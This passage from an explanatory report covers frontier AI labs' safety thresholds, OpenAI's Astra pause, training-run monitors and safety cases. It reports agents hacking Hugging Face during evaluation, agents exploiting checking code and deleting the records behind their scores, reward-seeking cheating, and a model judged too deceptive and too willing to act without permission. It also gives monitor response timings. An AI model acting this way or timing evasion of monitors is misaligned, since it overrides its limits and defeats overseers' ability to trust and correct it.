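| OpenAI, April 2025 | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automated AI research | At the lower threshold, stronger security. At the higher one, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review before wide use, including inside the company |
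| Anthropic, May 2025 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI dramatically speeds up the growth of AI capability | Stronger security. At the lower threshold, also a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned goals |

Anthropic's lower threshold depends on whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's whole job, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether progress has already sped up. A model could do that job without speeding up progress much if a shortage of chips was holding research back.

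OpenAI's Critical threshold applies if a model can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if the company produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, such as four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI could build about three more generations before it met the second condition. Its promise to stop development would then take effect late, so it is important to recognize a superhuman research scientist early.

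The promises also have exceptions. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. When a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind sends its response plan to its own councils for approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). All three companies decide for themselves whether a model they want to release has reached a threshold.

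OpenAI has applied a Critical threshold, though for hacking rather than self-improvement. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the threshold for cybersecurity. In July, agents it was evaluating had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold, and many other uses of Astra stopped until they met new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally classified the model as Critical and described the safeguards for releasing it.

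The threshold therefore had a real and expensive effect. But some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was still defining its new requirements, and the company itself judged when those requirements were sufficient. A similar threshold for self-improvement would probably be harder to apply, because a successful break-in is easier to recognize than a gradual change in who does the research.

*Pacing model development* also describes how OpenAI now watches its training runs. Automated monitors inspect a model's internal activity and its actions, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work they cover. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to either show that the alarm was false or pause the work, so an agent has an hour to act if both steps take the full time.

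*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a stricter limit, under which no AI system could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. It points out that nobody has clearly defined meaningful approval. If agents propose 1,000 changes to a training program in a day and an engineer accepts them all after reading a summary, the engineer has approved every change but may understand very few. The paper recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does most of this work.

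### The July letter and OpenAI's safety cases

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan, 2026). According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, they included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

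The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. It argues that no single company or country can slow down alone. A company that stopped while its rivals continued might fall behind, and none of them can currently check easily whether the others have stopped. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the effort and said it expected that AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

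OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, was more specific. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's paper treated full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to anticipate.

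Many of the guidelines address problems that self-play and related methods had already exposed:

- Developers should check training tasks for flaws and avoid rewarding a model that exploits them. Box surfing in hide-and-seek depended on a flaw of this kind.
- They should hide the model's reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that looks harmless. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had taken advantage of visible checking code.
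- They should store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. One of those agents had removed the records behind its own score.
- They should be able to trace where else they have used a misaligned model, for example to write or grade training data for its successor.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first three of these, and *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the fourth. The IT之家 article adds that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. If staff do not respond to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

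The proposal covers only training with reinforcement learning, not how people use a model afterwards, and it leaves the decision with OpenAI's own managers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted companies to treat an attempt at harmful behavior as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Otherwise a model could try to escape many times, and the company would record no incident until an attempt succeeded.

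### Developments since October 2026

OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI also said it believes the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access.

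Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models during training and internal use. Apollo planned to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be left out, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. This partly answers the objection that companies judge themselves. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of this pledge.

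On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside assessments during training and deployment. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* found that the accord went little further than existing commitments. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

Around the start of December, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model predicts text better.

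Perplexity is a doubtful guide to what a model gains from reinforcement learning. When Facebook trained its bargaining agents this way, they won better deals from their training partner, but their perplexity on human messages rose slightly, which would suggest they had become slightly less capable. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its own internal code. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, and oversight would have to rely heavily on them.

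InfoCom reported that Amodei had just proposed laws on the pace of AI development, and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident.

### Should oversight depend on whether a system still learns?

It is reasonable to treat programs that keep learning in use differently, because earlier test results may no longer apply once a program changes. Learning in use is also fairly simple to check for. A regulator can find out whether a device updates its weights in hospitals much more easily than whether a model has surpassed human scientists.

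But the condition does not cover faults that arise before release. Freezing KataGo's network did not remove its weakness to rings. The Absolute Zero models became less safe during training, so a rule that applied only after release would have come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, which normally leaves a model's weights unchanged. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He adds that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, the most dangerous learning happens before anyone decides whether to lock the system.

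The line between frozen and adaptive systems is also less clear than it was in 2019. The customer-service assistant that Shao and colleagues tested began giving refunds too readily because of records in its memory, although its weights never changed. It would count as locked under a rule about weights but not under a rule about behavior. Frequent releases also blur the line, because customers can face a system that changes every month even if no model learns in use. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but then found the new model too deceptive and too willing to act without permission.

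For these reasons, some people would make oversight depend on what a system can do and what people use it for. A frozen model that can break into hospitals' computers needs more attention than a music app that learns its listeners' tastes. The EU's AI Act already largely follows this principle, since learning in use adds duties only for systems that are high-risk for other reasons. The companies' research thresholds follow it too.

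Heavy review can also do harm by keeping a worse version in use. In the brain scan example, version A misses 8 per cent of bleeds and the current version misses 10 per cent. If the software examines 500 patients with bleeding every month, a six-month review of version A would mean about 60 more missed bleeds. Under the change control plan, the company could release version A as soon as it passed the tests. The plan would also stop version B, which would help most patients but miss almost a quarter of bleeds on the old scanners. A rule that allowed every update with a better average would put patients scanned on those machines at risk.

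The strictness of oversight should depend more on what a system can do and how it is used than on whether it keeps learning, though learning in use is a good reason to repeat the tests more often. A change control plan can take account of both, provided that someone can say in advance which changes are safe and how to recognize them. That is realistic for software that does one job and can be tested on scans with known answers. Nobody can yet write a similar list of permitted changes for a general-purpose model that helps to train its successor, and OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases of the standard used in aviation.
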